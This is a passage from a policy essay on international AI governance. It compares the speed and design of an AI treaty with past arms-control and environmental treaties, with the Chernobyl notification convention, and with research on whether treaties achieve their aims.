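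If the count for AI starts at Bletchley in 2023, the fastest of these intervals would end in 2032 and the middle one, 26 years, in 2049. Published forecasts of AI progress vary widely. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project described a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined estimate of more than 2,700 AI researchers was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. A treaty that took the middle interval of 26 years would come too late under most of these forecasts.

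The delays were due more to how long governments waited before they wanted a result than to how long negotiation takes. After years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of the 1963 test ban in under two weeks, and it entered into force about two months after they signed it.

### Six months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Fallout spread across Europe, and the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident. Neighbouring governments had no treaty right to an earlier warning.

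On 21 May 1986, the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to have two agreements drafted, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and adopted both texts by consensus on 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members approved them on 26 September, and the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The notification convention entered into force on 27 October, six months and a day after the Chernobyl explosion, and the assistance convention followed in February 1987.

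Under the notification convention, a government that has an accident must act in this order:

1. It tells the IAEA and any country that the radiation may affect "forthwith", giving the time, place and nature of the accident.
2. It promptly adds what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken or planned.
3. It updates this information as the emergency develops, including when the emergency has ended or is likely to end.
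4. It answers questions from affected countries as far as it reasonably can.

Each party also names an office that sends and receives warnings, and the IAEA keeps the list. The United States and China have published no such details about their AI channel. The assistance convention lets a country ask others for experts and equipment, which governments list with the IAEA in advance. The requesting country directs the work on its own territory.

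The disaster explains much of the speed, but the negotiators could also build on guidelines for reporting and assistance that the IAEA had published in 1984 and 1985. Governments with nuclear power stations wanted to restore public confidence in them, and the notification convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. The United States became bound only in October 1988 and the United Kingdom only in March 1990, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1997), though most countries with nuclear power said they would observe the convention in the meantime. The convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

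Governments also agreed on the convention quickly because it required little of them. It doesn't cover nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers promised to report weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour. It applies only if radiation is likely to cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The Netherlands wanted governments to report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference passed such proposals to the Board for later discussion. A country can insist that others keep its information confidential. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, blamed the delay in April on a failure to grasp the scale of the accident, and a duty to report would not have corrected that failure.

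Nobody had to close a reactor or build a safer one. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers the plants themselves, took effect only in October 1996, ten years after Chernobyl. It relies mainly on governments reviewing each other's reports.

Governments could probably agree within months on a duty to report AI incidents if they drafted it before an emergency. Limits on training would be at least as hard to agree on as the slower convention. Waiting for an accident to create the political will is dangerous because the damage might be irreversible. It makes sense only if smaller accidents come first and governments treat them as warnings.

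### Regimes that began without a great power

Washington's refusal of global governance is a serious obstacle, but regimes have started without a great power before, or come close to it.

| Regime | Missing power | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1970 | China, France | Both joined in 1992 | They could keep their weapons, and the Cold War was over |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | United States, until days before it took effect | The Senate approved it in April 1997 | Chemical companies feared losing trade with members |
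| Kyoto Protocol, 2005 | United States, and at first Russia | Russia ratified in 2004; the United States never did | The EU backed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization; Washington objected to the cost and to the lack of limits for China |
| Landmine ban, 1999 | United States, Russia, China | None has joined | Their armies wanted to keep the option, and staying out cost them little |

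Great powers joined agreements when membership demanded little of them or staying out meant losing trade. The Montreal Protocol used a similar mix, trade restrictions and a fund, to persuade China and India to join, and *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) concludes that the fund mattered most. Moral pressure alone seems to have had less effect.

A treaty can help even if some great powers do not join, as the landmine ban did by reducing the use and sale of mines. But it becomes fragile when its members fear a country outside it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the ban. Great powers that join can also leave. The Environmental Law Institute's *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes that the United States withdrew from the Paris climate agreement for a second time in January 2026.

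An AI coalition could offer the leading powers customers and withhold supplies from them. The Netherlands, which joined both coalitions of 2026, has ASML, which makes chip-making machines. But using that leverage against Washington would invite retaliation, and most of the coalition's members depend on American models and American protection. Joining would also require the two leading powers to give up far more than China and France did when they joined the NPT. A regime that started by protecting model weights and reporting incidents would require less of them. The Shenzhen understandings suggest that leaders who reject global rules may still accept narrow bilateral ones.

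Governments may also be more willing to let an international body rule on whether they have broken a treaty than to let it punish them. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* suggests that the U.S. government tolerates bodies that make such rulings because they leave the penalty to other states, which are unlikely to act together against the United States.

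### Whether treaties achieve their aims

The broadest evidence on this question comes from a review that Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, as one of the researchers told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?*

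Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no significant effect on average, and some seemed to do harm. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic reward, knowing they will face few consequences.

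For treaties outside trade and finance, the researchers compared four features that negotiators can include: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. An AI treaty that relied on inspections and published reports alone may therefore change little, because nobody would have to act on the findings.

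The review is weaker evidence against an AI treaty than its headline suggests. It could include only treaties that researchers had studied quantitatively, out of more than 250,000. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties have either failed or not been studied rigorously enough. An average across security treaties is also a poor guide to the best of them, and no study can observe the nuclear wars that arms control may have prevented. When almost every country has joined a treaty, as with the Montreal Protocol, researchers have hardly any non-members to compare with members. The result on enforcement could arise partly because governments accept penalties mainly for rules they already intend to keep. But a treaty can attract mainly states that are already willing to comply and still restrain them after they join, as Simmons and Hopkins argued in *The Constraining Power of International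 Treaties* (2005).

Studies that measured a treaty's effect from its signing found larger effects than those that measured from ratification, and studies that measured from its entry into force found no effect. The researchers think that negotiating and signing change what officials regard as normal. If so, an AI treaty could do some good years before it becomes law. Another possible explanation is that governments sign treaties when they are already changing course.

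Trade deals may work because they largely enforce themselves. A country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, whereas a government that mistreats its own citizens does other governments no direct harm. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* makes this distinction and adds that disarmament needs independent inspection, because everyone has an interest in each state's compliance. An agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier training would resemble both trade deals and disarmament. Each country could respond to a breach by resuming its own training, but that would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to reduce. Penalties such as losing access to chips or markets would punish the violator without requiring the other country to resume training.

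### Power in one place

An international body strong enough to stop dangerous AI might become dangerous itself. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make lasting totalitarian rule more likely, partly because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with or flee to. A permanent world tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, so a plan that prevented extinction by creating one would not remove existential risk.

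The danger posed by an international body depends on what it controls. An agency that reads power meters and reports to governments could abuse little except the secrets it learns. One that licenses every large training run could favour some countries or sell its approval. A single world laboratory like the proposed MAGIC would hold the most capable AI, and whoever took control of it might be able to act without anyone's consent.

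A race could concentrate power too. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of a winning national project would gain a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup more likely to succeed. An international inspectorate with no army and no AI models of its own looks fairly safe by comparison. Governments could limit its power further by assigning inspection and licensing to separate bodies, or by making its mandate expire unless they renewed it. But each of these protections would also make the inspectorate slower to stop a dangerous project.

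Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes binding international rules only on loss of control over advanced AI and on its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Governments would cooperate voluntarily on tests and incident reports and decide everything else for themselves. This would resemble the approach governments took after the 2008 financial crisis, when they agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system and left most other banking rules to each country.

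His rules would cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also showed abilities well beyond earlier ones. That is probably too narrow, since Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of its 2026 models, though he wants the threshold reviewed regularly. The banking standards are also soft law, and they work because national regulators with real powers apply them. Most governments have no such regulator for frontier AI.

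A treaty can have few members whether or not its rules are narrow. Hoffman's team found signs that treaties achieve less as more countries negotiate them, perhaps because each additional government weakens the text. An agreement on frontier AI could at first cover most of the danger with only the United States, China and the countries that supply their chips. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of the NPT's text between themselves before opening it to all other countries.

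A small group of governments can look like a cartel. Stauffacher cites a UN finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the main international AI initiatives. He expects most of them to reject binding rules unless they get access to AI in return. The NPT made a similar promise to share peaceful nuclear technology, and many poorer countries have been disappointed with the result. Consent from countries outside the group would matter little for today's largest training runs, but it would matter more once capable open-weight models ran everywhere, or once a company that was refused permission at home looked for another government to host it.

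A small group of governments has an advantage only if it includes the right states. The six governments on Canada's list of signatories to the Paris call are a small group, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the leading Chinese developers are all based in other countries. The American and Chinese governments together could do more than those six.
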